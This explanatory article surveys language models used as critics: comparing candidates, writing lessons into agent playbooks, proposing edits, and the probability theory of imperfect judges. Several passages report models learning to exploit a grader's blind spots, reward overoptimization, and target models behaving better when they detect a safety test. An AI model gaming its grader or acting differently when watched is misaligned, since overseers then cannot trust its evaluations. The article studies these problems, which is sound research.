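# Language models as critics of other models' outputs: comparing candidates, writing lessons and proposing edits, and how reliable each is

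## What a critic model is asked to do

A critic model is a language model asked to judge, explain or improve the output of a language model, possibly its own. Researchers also call it a reviewer or an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The output can be almost anything a model produces, such as a chat reply, a proof, a program or a plan for an experiment. People ask critics to do three things: say which of two candidates is better or will turn out better, write guidelines based on a history of attempts, and suggest changes to a draft. In each case the critic gives an opinion, which can be wrong. A checker, by contrast, is a program, test suite or answer key that settles correctness without any model's opinion.

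### Three requests about one function

The median of a list of numbers is the middle value once the numbers are in order. A list of even length has two middle values, and its median is their average. Suppose a model has written two Python functions for the job, a short one and a long one:

```python
# short version
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

# long version
def median(xs):
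    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Both versions return 2 for the list [3, 1, 2]. They differ on [1, 3, 2, 5], a test case used as a worked example in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024). The long version correctly returns 2.5, but the short version returns 3 because it takes the upper of the two middle values instead of averaging them.

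In a pairwise judgement, the critic receives the task description, both functions in some order and usually a line or two on what "better" means. It returns a verdict, often after some reasoning, such as that the long version wins because it handles lists of even length and the short one does not. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines pairwise judgement similarly and also lets the critic declare a tie. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), uses a more general notation, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a score for each, a ranking or a selection. A pairwise judgement is the case n = 2.

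Scoring 20 candidates one at a time takes far fewer judgments than comparing all 190 pairs. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. A critic can also be asked to compare untested ideas and predict which will score higher once somebody tries them, a result that nobody can look up yet.

How a verdict is used depends on who asked for it. An application can generate several answers and show the user only the one the critic rates highest. A benchmark can combine thousands of verdicts to rank systems. A developer can use the verdicts to train the next model to produce the kind of answer the critic rates highly.

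For the second request, the critic reads a history of past attempts and writes a lesson. Suppose a model has attempted the median task five times, and each attempt has left a trajectory that records the code the model wrote, the responses it received and the outcome. All five attempts sort the list. Three then return the middle element and fail, while the other two average the middle pair when the list has even length and pass. A critic that reads all five might write this lesson: "Before submitting a function that picks out a middle element, run it on a list of even length." The lesson is deliberately broader than a repair of the median function because it is meant to help with tasks the model has not seen yet.

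The lesson then goes into the memory of an agent, a model that works through a task over many steps. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored collection of lessons a playbook and describes a three-step loop: the model grows the playbook from its own trajectories, judges which lessons help, and puts some or all of them in the prompt for later tasks. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is stored in the playbook's text.

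The third request is for a change to a single candidate. If the request says no more than that, a critic could return "handle edge cases better", which is true but too vague to act on. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) calls for feedback that is "specific", meaning it points to the part to change, and "actionable", meaning it contains a step likely to improve the result. In the paper's example, a function adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and the feedback points to the loop and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. For the median function, a good edit proposal points to the last line and says that an even-length list needs the average of the two middle values. The critic may supply the replacement code or leave that to whoever revises the draft.

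Revision often runs in rounds. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese grammar, one model revises a sentence and the critic diagnoses the result. These steps repeat until the critic issues a termination message or the rounds run out, so the critic can also stop the work. A critic that misses the even-length error ends the loop with the error still in place, and this does happen. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT review its own mathematics, the feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances.

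### Why people use critics

Most of what people want from language models can't be checked automatically. A median function doesn't need a critic, because a handful of test cases can check it in milliseconds. But a travel blog post has no answer key, and counting the words it shares with a reference text is a poor measure of its quality. Human judgement remains the standard for this kind of work, but Zheng and colleagues called it "exceptionally slow and costly", and the amount of material to judge has grown a great deal since then.

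Software shows most clearly how AI output can outgrow human review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, so the remaining human reviews were also less likely to include one. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew more slowly than pull requests, so their share declined slightly. That speaks against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues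 point out that revert rates miss defects. The company also had unlimited AI budgets, and most firms have probably not gone as far.

People disagree about how far critic models should go. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some people who see human review as the bottleneck and others who want people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM takes the first view and includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions for AI agents.

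*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a better argument for critics than speed, which is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer might read the short version of the median function three times without noticing the bug, but see it within ten seconds when told to try `[1, 3, 2, 5]`. A critic can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided that a person checks its claims.

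The same error rate is more serious when a critic's verdicts feed training instead of going to a person. A wrong verdict gives one user a bad answer, but repeated errors in training can give a model a bad habit. For example, a critic that favors longer code gets the median pair right because the correct version happens to be longer, so that verdict doesn't reveal the bias. Training on ten thousand pairs judged this way, however, teaches the next model to write longer code, whether or not it is correct. Saunders and colleagues described the same danger with careless human evaluators, where a model can learn to produce answers that look good to the grader but have flaws in the places the grader tends to miss.

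Critics also help supervise AI systems, where their mistakes are harder to notice from outside. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argued that AI systems could help supervise more capable ones if the supervisor's abilities keep pace and it stays aligned with its developers' goals. Neither condition is assured, and the paper concedes that the approach means automating decisions further and "quite possibly obscuring" them. There are some early signs that people are reviewing AI work less. In open-source repositories for AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests with traces of AI authorship typically got human review less often than the rest, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than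 with how reviewers treat AI code.

### Where the practice came from

All three requests developed within about a year. In June 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who were shown those critiques found about 50% more flaws. That December Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model critique and revise its own harmful replies using a short list of principles, then use the same principles to choose the better of two replies. Those choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training, while the labels for helpfulness still came from people. Written lessons followed in March 2023 with Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion*, in which an agent reads its failed attempt and the score, writes down what went wrong and keeps the last few notes for the next try. The agent solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, against 80%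 for GPT-4, the best earlier result. Self-Refine appeared the same month, with a single model drafting, commenting and revising; it gained about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks but almost nothing in mathematics. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and reported that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The models in all of these papers are now several generations old.

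### What "reliable" can mean

No single measure captures how reliable a critic is. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) splits a judge's reliability into four components, including the validity of its verdicts and its resistance to bias, and measures each one separately. Lessons and edits also need to be tested for whether they help.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. For the median functions, anyone can check a verdict by running the code. For two chat replies, the best available standard is usually which one people preferred, so accuracy means agreement with human raters, who disagree with one another. Random guessing also gets about half of all pairs right, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note in *Reliability without Validity* that 85% agreement on MT-Bench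 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

A critic's verdict can also be right when its explanation is wrong. In the opening example of the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 compares two replies about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. It reasonably prefers a reply with three clear examples to a repetitive one, but it also calls that reply accurate. The first of the three examples says the purchases raise mortgage rates, when buying bonds normally lowers them.

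Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly gave two judges from one provider the same comparisons and found that their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on the worst question. A stricter test, the swap test, repeats a comparison with the candidates in opposite order and checks whether the same candidate wins.

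Bias is error that leans in one direction. Repeating a question can reduce the effect of random inconsistency, but not of bias. Taking the majority of five answers helps if a critic wavers at random around the right one, but a critic that favours whichever function comes first will make the same mistake five times if the order stays the same. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but favoured one position. When every pair appeared in both orders, which should give each position half the wins, one position took about 69% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the wins almost exactly evenly. Some developers tell the critic not to be biased, as the judging prompt in *ReflectRM* (2026) does for position and length, but including that instruction doesn't show that the critic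 follows it.

Lessons can fail in ways that a comparison cannot. A lesson can be true but useless, such as "Sort the list before looking for the median" when all five of the model's attempts already sorted the list. A lesson can also be false. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old logs of a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulated household. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 lessons in a row about a tomato and a microwave.

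A lesson that sounds sensible but does harm is worse. One playbook that Pham and colleagues studied included a rule that the agent should always supply a non-empty answer when closing a task, though many of the tasks called for no answer. With rules like this one in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, against 37.5% without them. The model that judged the lessons had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Comparing the agent's results with and without the lessons exposed the problem, which a closer reading of the rule probably would not have done.

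An edit proposal has to pass through more stages to be useful. The critic must spot a real error, the next version must change in response (uptake), and the change must fix the problem (repair). *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with the same underlying model in every role. In a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors, compared with 64% of warnings in an open discussion among three peers who all had to approve the answer. Yet useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time in the pipeline and 93.5% of the time in the discussion, and the repair rates were 5.1% and 28.6%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the figures do not isolate a cause, but they show that a system with more accurate criticism can make less use of it.

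The median function can go wrong at either of the later stages. After the critic mentions lists of even length, the coding model may acknowledge the point but resubmit the short version unchanged. Or it may wrongly average the upper middle value and the one after it, so the function returns 4 for [1, 3, 2, 5], which is further from the correct median of 2.5 than the original result.

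## How the comparison, the lessons and the edits are produced

### Comparing two candidates

A pairwise judgement usually starts from a template, a prompt with gaps for the task and the two candidates. For the median functions it could look like this:

```text
Task: Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

Candidate A:
{short version}

Candidate B:
{long version}

Which candidate gives the right answer on more inputs? Ignore length and style.
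First describe the most important difference between the two.
Then finish with a single line: "Verdict: A" or "Verdict: B".
```

A program fills in the prompt template, sends the prompt to the critic and reads the verdict from the last line of the reply. Many applications discard the rest.

A language model writes from left to right, so a critic's explanation can shape its verdict only if the explanation comes first. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which studies web-browsing agents, uses both orders. Its critic writes its thoughts before labelling a single attempt a success or a failure, but when it picks the best of several attempts, it gives the winner's number before the analysis. Unless the model reasons privately before it replies, as many current models do, it can then only justify a choice it has already made.

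Even when a model explains its reasoning first, it can reach a correct verdict through a bad argument, as GPT-4 did when comparing the two Federal Reserve replies. With only two possible answers, it can often be right by chance. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs. Flawed critiques accompanied about 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Critiques were judged by their similarity to the human ones, so a sound objection that the human never raised might count as a flaw. Still, correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom produces the right number.

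This matters when developers train a critic by rewarding correct verdicts, because the reward also reinforces the lucky arguments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, add a reward for the critique itself. A helper model, which starts from a set of 12,000 human critiques, lists the key points that a good critique of the pair should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique's score is

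2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. An error lowers the score more than an omission does, and a critique with the wrong verdict scores zero. The finished critic works without the helper.

A bare "B" also hides how close the call was. Some models reveal the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) they could have written next, so a program can look up the letters A and B at the point where the verdict goes. If a and b are the logarithms of those two probabilities, the critic's preference for B is

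P(B) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = −1.8 and b = −0.3, that comes to 82%. The method works less well after a long written explanation, because the explanation usually determines the verdict and the probability is then close to 0 or 1. Asking several times and counting the verdicts is an alternative, but it takes more compute. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried both scoring each candidate by a token probability and comparing candidates head to head. The two methods performed about equally well, and the researchers focused on head-to-head comparison because it doesn't need access to token probabilities.

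The swap test repeats the call with the same prompt but the two functions exchanged. The program then matches each letter to the function it stood for in that call. "B" followed by "A" means the long version won twice. "B" followed by "B" means each function won once, both times in position B.

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, report two figures from this procedure. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the same candidate wins in both orders, and pair accuracy is the share on which the right candidate wins in both. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to questions about images, its consistency was 80.1% and its pair accuracy was 52.9%. It therefore picked the wrong answer in both orders on 27.2% of pairs, more than the 19.9% on which its choice changed with the order. The swap test detects only choices that change, so it misses these consistent errors.

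Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts. A developer with access to token probabilities can instead average each candidate's probability across the two orders, so that 82% in one and 40% in the other become 61%. On a large benchmark, each pair can be judged once in a random order, which avoids the second call. This stops position from favouring any one system on average, but individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before.

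Jwa and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that the critic needs better instructions. Their critic writes a judging prompt for the difficult pair, judges again, comments on its own decision and uses the comments to revise a general set of judging guidelines, which serve as lessons for itself. It updates the guidelines after every four such pairs. The process takes 3.9 times as much computation as a single verdict per pair, compared with 10.9 times if the critic does the extra work on every pair.

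### From verdicts to a ranking

To rank many systems, a benchmark has to combine its verdicts. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. With those strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling all the strengths leaves every probability the same.

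Suppose a critic prefers model X to model Y on 20 of 30 questions, and Y to model Z on 20 of 30. X must then be twice as strong as Y, and Y twice as strong as Z, so their strengths are 4, 2 and 1. Although nobody has compared X with Z yet, these strengths give X a predicted win rate of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, against Z.

The prediction can fail badly. If Z beats X on 20 of 30 questions, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. All three models now have 30 wins from 60 comparisons, so their fitted strengths are equal and the ranking shows a three-way tie, even though the critic clearly preferred one model in every pair.

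Elo ratings, which are used in chess, follow the same curve on another scale. A two-to-one advantage equals a gap of about 120 points, so the original X, Y and Z would have ratings of 240, 120 and 0. Elo adjusts the ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together, which suits a tournament that keeps adding entrants.

Neither method corrects for a critic's bias, so a preference for long answers carries over into the ranking. Position bias is easier to handle, because analysts can add a constant for whichever candidate was shown first and estimate it along with the candidates' strengths, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

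### Turning attempts into lessons

Systems that write lessons all repeat a loop in which they attempt a task, reflect on the attempt, store the lesson and reuse it. They differ mostly in which attempts they learn from and what they do with old lessons when new ones arrive.

Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion uses notes on its failures, about three at most, only when it retries the same task. A note that the median function failed on [1, 3, 2, 5] helps with the next version of that function, but the agent doesn't see the note when it moves on to parsing dates. On programming tasks, Reflexion relies on unit tests that the model writes itself, so a faulty test can lead to a note about an error that isn't there.

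Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *ExpeL* to carry lessons from one task to another. The agent first collects successes and failures on a set of training tasks. The model then reads a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, and edits a list of rules by adding a rule, rewording one, or voting for or against one. A new rule starts with two points, each rewording or vote in favour adds a point, and each vote against removes one. The program deletes any rule that reaches zero. The model votes on whether a rule seems to fit the attempts in the prompt, and nobody reruns the tasks without the rule to see whether it made a difference.

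ReasoningBank learns while the agent is working, without access to correct answers. The same model that acts also judges whether each attempt succeeded. After a success, it explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it works out the cause and how to prevent a repeat. Either way, it can write up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation, and it is told not to mention particular websites or queries. In one case, an agent looking for the date of a customer's first purchase checked only the "Recent Orders" table and gave the wrong date. With a stored lesson from earlier tasks, the agent opened the full order history and found the right date.

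To find relevant lessons, ReasoningBank turns each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task. Ouyang and colleagues use only one past task by default because the agent succeeded less often when they retrieved more. At each step, the agent must discuss whether to use each lesson. ReasoningBank adds new lessons without merging or pruning any.

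The main weakness is that the success label can be wrong. If the critic mistakes a failure for a success, it gets the wrong instructions and explains why a failed approach worked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and one of their variants relies less on labels. In that variant, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the model compares the attempts directly to see what separates the good ones from the bad.

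Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, takes a different approach to storage. Its memory is a single document, and after each question a curator writes a new version of it:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the old memory, xᵢ the question and ỹᵢ the model's answer. The curator, usually the same model with a different prompt, has no answer key, so it must judge whether the answer was good. It can add a strategy, correct an old one or drop it. The memory can hold code as well as advice. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination, stored it and reused it on later puzzles. A second variant looks up the three most similar earlier questions and updates the memory before it answers.

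### Why rewriting a playbook loses detail

A curator that rewrites the whole memory can delete a lesson by failing to copy it. If each rewrite preserved 99% of the details, only 37% would remain after 100 rewrites. A single rewrite can also erase most of the memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents complete everyday tasks by writing code. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the memory had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a memory. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens.

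Their alternative, ACE, updates the playbook without having a model rewrite all of it. It splits the work between three roles, which can all use the same model. The Generator attempts the task. The Reflector reads the trajectory and fills in a form with the error, its root cause, the correct approach and the key insight. The Curator reads the form and the existing playbook, and writes only what is missing. Ordinary code then adds the new lesson to the playbook, with an identifier and two counters for how often the Reflector has tagged it as helpful or harmful.

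In one worked example in the prompts, an agent has to add up payments to roommates. It guesses who the roommates are from words like "rent" in the payment descriptions and gets 79, when the correct answer is 1,068. The Reflector traces the error to using the wrong source of information, and the Curator adds a rule to look up relationships in the phone's contacts. The Reflector can use correct code and test results when they are available. The Curator is reminded that the agent won't have the answers later, so the lesson has to make sense without them.

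The Curator's prompt for AppWorld only lets it add lessons, so it can't change or remove existing ones, whether good or bad. A separate step can merge near-duplicates and remove lessons with poor counts, but the counts are only as accurate as the Reflector's tags, as the harmful rule in Pham and colleagues' playbook showed.

Adding without rewriting also makes the playbook grow. Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) tested ACE as a rival to their own system in *RIZZ*. They found that its playbook passed 130,000 tokens on one benchmark and eventually exceeded their model's 200,000-token limit on another. Some of that growth is probably avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues got nearly identical accuracy on a financial task when they limited the playbook to 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

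RIZZ is stricter about what it stores. A checker scores each answer, so the system works only on tasks that have one. Only answers that score well enough can become examples or feed into general rules. The system records failures as specific mistakes, because a broad prohibition drawn from one bad answer could interfere with other tasks. It also sorts its memory into branches for different kinds of task and caps the prompt at 64,000 tokens.

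Some agents may not need all this machinery. In *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent given little more than an instruction to improve its own prompt and tools matched ACE on AppWorld at 20% to 70% of the cost.

A model can also be trained to act on a lesson without keeping it in the prompt. In *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model names the step at which an attempt went wrong and writes a lesson about it. The program restores the environment to that step, and the model tries again with the lesson in its prompt. Training then teaches the model to take the revised action without the lesson. This saves space in the prompt, but a developer who later finds that the lesson was wrong can't simply delete it.

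### Proposing and testing edits

The simplest way to get an edit is to ask for a critique in ordinary prose and then for a revision that takes it into account, as Self-Refine does. The reviser can change any part of the draft, which is useful when the draft needs restructuring but otherwise risky. A model that rewrites the whole median function to fix its last line can break the sorting, and nobody can then tell whether a change in the test results came from the critique or from the reviser's other changes.

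An edit-only template narrows the job:

```text
Below are a function and a list of requested changes.
Make the requested changes and leave every other line exactly as it is.
If a request is wrong or unclear, return the function unchanged and explain why.
```

Function:
{short version}

Requested changes:
1. Last line: for a list of even length, return the average of the
   two middle values.
```

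A program can enforce the restriction by comparing the two versions line by line and rejecting any change not specified in the critique. But the template depends heavily on the critic's diagnosis. If the critic points to the wrong line, the reviser isn't allowed to fix the real problem, even if it could have spotted it.

A critic can propose edits in a fixed format that includes a diagnosis. *KARMA* (Miao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) improves an advertising agent at Alibaba that recommends changes to budgets, bids or the products on show. The agent's knowledge is stored in six files. Each of the critic's proposals gives a failure, a diagnosis, a change, the file to change and a reason to think the change will help in other cases. For the median function, the failure would be that it returns 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5], and the diagnosis would be that it lacks a case for even lengths. The proposal would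 then be to change the last line to average the two middle values. The critic reads successful attempts as well as failed ones, because a rule that fixes a failure can also apply to cases the agent already gets right.

The critic in KARMA proposes edits but can't make them. A separate model checks the proposals against the current files and makes at most three edits per cycle, or none if it is unsure. The agent then works through 160 validation cases. If its average score rises by at least 0.01, the edits stay. Otherwise, the program restores the old files.

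That threshold is fairly low, since two extra correct cases out of 160 are enough to meet it. Each case is worth one point, half for choosing the right type of action and half for the right direction. A gain that small could be chance if the agent's answers vary between runs, so it makes sense to test the final version on another 160 cases that the process never used, as Miao and colleagues do. The edits are also accepted or rejected as a group, so a harmful one can be kept alongside two good ones. The score measures agreement with actions in past logs, not whether following the agent's advice would have increased sales.

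GEPA, a prompt optimiser from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), applies the same principle to whole prompts. It runs the current prompt on a few tasks, and a model reads the trajectories, diagnoses the errors and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. For the next round, GEPA picks from the prompts that score best on at least one validation task, so it can still build on a prompt that has a lower average but is the only one to solve an unusual task.

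Measuring every candidate takes many runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran GEPA on AppWorld, validation used 1,026 of its 1,455 runs. A score also doesn't distinguish a general strategy from a detail left over from training. The prompt GEPA produced includes advice on sorting files by date that sends March files to a folder called Rome, April files to Santorini and the rest to Berlin. Those names presumably come from a single training task, and they can stay in the prompt as long as they don't lower the score.

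Without a checker, the score used to decide whether to keep an edit has to come from another critic. *Autoresearch for Marketplace Catalogs* (Ravisankar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at the marketplace Thumbtack, where it writes the tags that plumbers, photographers and other professionals use to choose the jobs they want. An editor model changes one thing at a time in the prompt that generates the tags, each time targeting a weak point it hasn't worked on in the last two rounds. A judge model scores the new tags on six criteria, and seven more critics, each with a persona such as a product manager or a working professional, adjust the score, mostly by subtracting penalties. The edit is kept only if the total rises.

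A loop like this improves whatever the judge rewards. Thumbtack's judge originally gave the tag "Appliances" full marks for clarity, although the tag is useless to an appliance repairer. Product managers caught the problem, and after recalibration the tag scored at most 1 out of 3. To avoid shared blind spots, the company uses OpenAI models to generate and judge the tags and an Anthropic model for the editor and the seven critics. The generator and the main judge still come from the same family, so some of that risk remains. People review every set of tags before it goes live.

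### Systems that combine the requests

Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described in 2025, uses comparisons, lessons and edits to develop research hypotheses. One agent proposes hypotheses and another reviews them. Each hypothesis is then given an initial Elo rating of 1200 and entered in a tournament. A ranking agent decides the matches, using a simulated multi-turn debate for the leading hypotheses and a quicker comparison for the rest.

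A meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and writes down recurring faults. The system adds this text to the other agents' prompts in the next round. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. Its versions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad edit doesn't remove a good hypothesis. Because critics decide every match, a rising Elo rating shows only that they prefer the newer hypotheses. Experiments are needed to show whether those hypotheses are true.

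The 2026 pipeline from Ahlqvist and colleagues combines edits and comparisons to make safety tests more realistic. It builds on Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the surrounding software to see whether a target model misbehaves. The target may notice that the scenario is fake and behave better than it would in real use.

In the most used version, the auditor drafts four candidates for its next action. A second copy of the target, acting as the feedback model, reads each draft and explains what makes it look like a test. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target picks whichever of the old and new versions looks more like real use. Each draft goes through two rounds of this, and the four winners then compete in a knockout bracket. One action therefore takes eight critiques, eight rewrites and eleven comparisons, and an audit can last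 30 turns. Only the winning action stays in the auditor's context, so the auditor doesn't learn from the critiques and may make the same mistake on the next turn.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the share of audits that another copy of the model judged more realistic than a real conversation rose from 10% to 26%. The same model had also guided the edits and chosen the winner. This makes more sense here than in most applications, where it would be circular, because the aim is to find out whether this particular model can tell an audit from a real conversation.

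The rewriting also made the audits drift from the behaviour they were supposed to test, most of all when GPT-5.5 was the target. To find the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, in a small test with ten audits per arrangement. The audits stayed on topic only when Opus 4.8 was the feedback model. About 49% of its critiques took the purpose of the audit into account, compared with 9% of GPT-5.5's. The head-to-head comparisons did not guard against the drift, because the model judged which version looked more like real use, and an off-topic version could easily win.

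## What probability theory says about an imperfect critic

A little algebra shows that the harm from a critic's errors depends on how its verdicts are used. A critic that is right 60% of the time can raise accuracy by a few points when it chooses between two answers, but it can lower accuracy when it edits answers that are already mostly right.

### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q and writes two answers independently. With probability q² both are right, and the critic can't go wrong. With probability 2q(1 − q) exactly one is right, and only then does the critic's skill matter. If it picks the right answer in those cases with probability p, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

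q² + 2q(1 − q)p

At q = 0.5, a critic with p = 0.6 brings success to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, and one with p = 0.95 brings it to 0.725. Even a perfect critic reaches only 0.75, because both answers are wrong a quarter of the time.

The gain over a single answer is q(1 − q)(2p − 1). It is largest at q = 0.5 and shrinks for models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. At q = 0.9, a perfect critic adds nine percentage points and the 60% critic adds 1.8.

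These figures are optimistic, because two answers from one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, q still averages 0.5, but exactly one answer is right in only 18% of pairs instead of 50%. The 95% critic then adds 8.1 points instead of 22.5. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B solves 27% of its attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

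### Choosing among many

With more candidates, there is more likely to be a right answer in the pile, but also a wrong one that fools the critic. Take a critic that accepts or rejects each candidate separately, in a system that submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Let t be the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong ones. A candidate is both right and acceptable to the critic with probability a = qt, and the critic accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = qt + (1 − q)f. Iyengar proves that with N candidates the chance of submitting a right answer is

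(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which extra candidates do not raise. The second is the chance that the critic accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. With q = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, ten candidates include at least one right answer 89% of the time, but the system submits a right answer only 52% of the time, and adding more candidates cannot raise that above 53%.

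Submitting the top-scored candidate instead gives the critic's rare, extreme mistakes more weight. In a simple example, half of all answers are right, and the critic gives each of those 9 out of 10. It gives wrong answers a 5, except for one in fifty that is persuasive enough to get a 10. The top-scored answer is then right 74% of the time with two candidates and 92% of the time with eight. With a hundred candidates, the figure drops to 37%, because 63% of such batches contain at least one persuasive wrong answer, which outscores every right one.

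A developer who tested this critic on batches of up to six would have seen success rise with each increase in batch size. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that results with a lot of computation generally can't be predicted from results with a little.

When quality comes in degrees, the score is quality plus error, and choosing the highest score selects for both. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average amount by which the winner's score is too high:

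√(V(1 − λ)) × m

V is the variance of the critic's error, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real quality. The last term, m, is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner of four is overrated by 7.3 points on average and the winner of 16 by 12.5. The winner of 16 is also truly 12.5 points better than the average candidate, but a perfect critic would have picked one 17.7 points better than average.

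Training a model to please a critic has a similar effect, with far more pressure on the critic's weak spots. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judgement, and researchers optimised against an imperfect imitation of it. The gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the gain to the amount of data behind the critic. They find that it grows roughly as

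√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic, and K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may make the model worse. By this rule, training the critic on a million comparisons instead of a thousand raises the best attainable gain by only about 41%.

### When an edit is worth making

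An edit can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so its expected net gain is

(1 − q) × detection × uptake × successful fix − q × spoilage

Detection is the chance that the critic spots the error in a wrong answer, and spoilage is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. Suppose 80% of drafts are right, detection is 50%, the reviser acts on 80% of the warnings about wrong answers, and 70% of the resulting changes correct the answer. Those corrections raise accuracy by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Spoilage of 7% would cancel this gain, since 0.8 × 0.07 is also 0.056.

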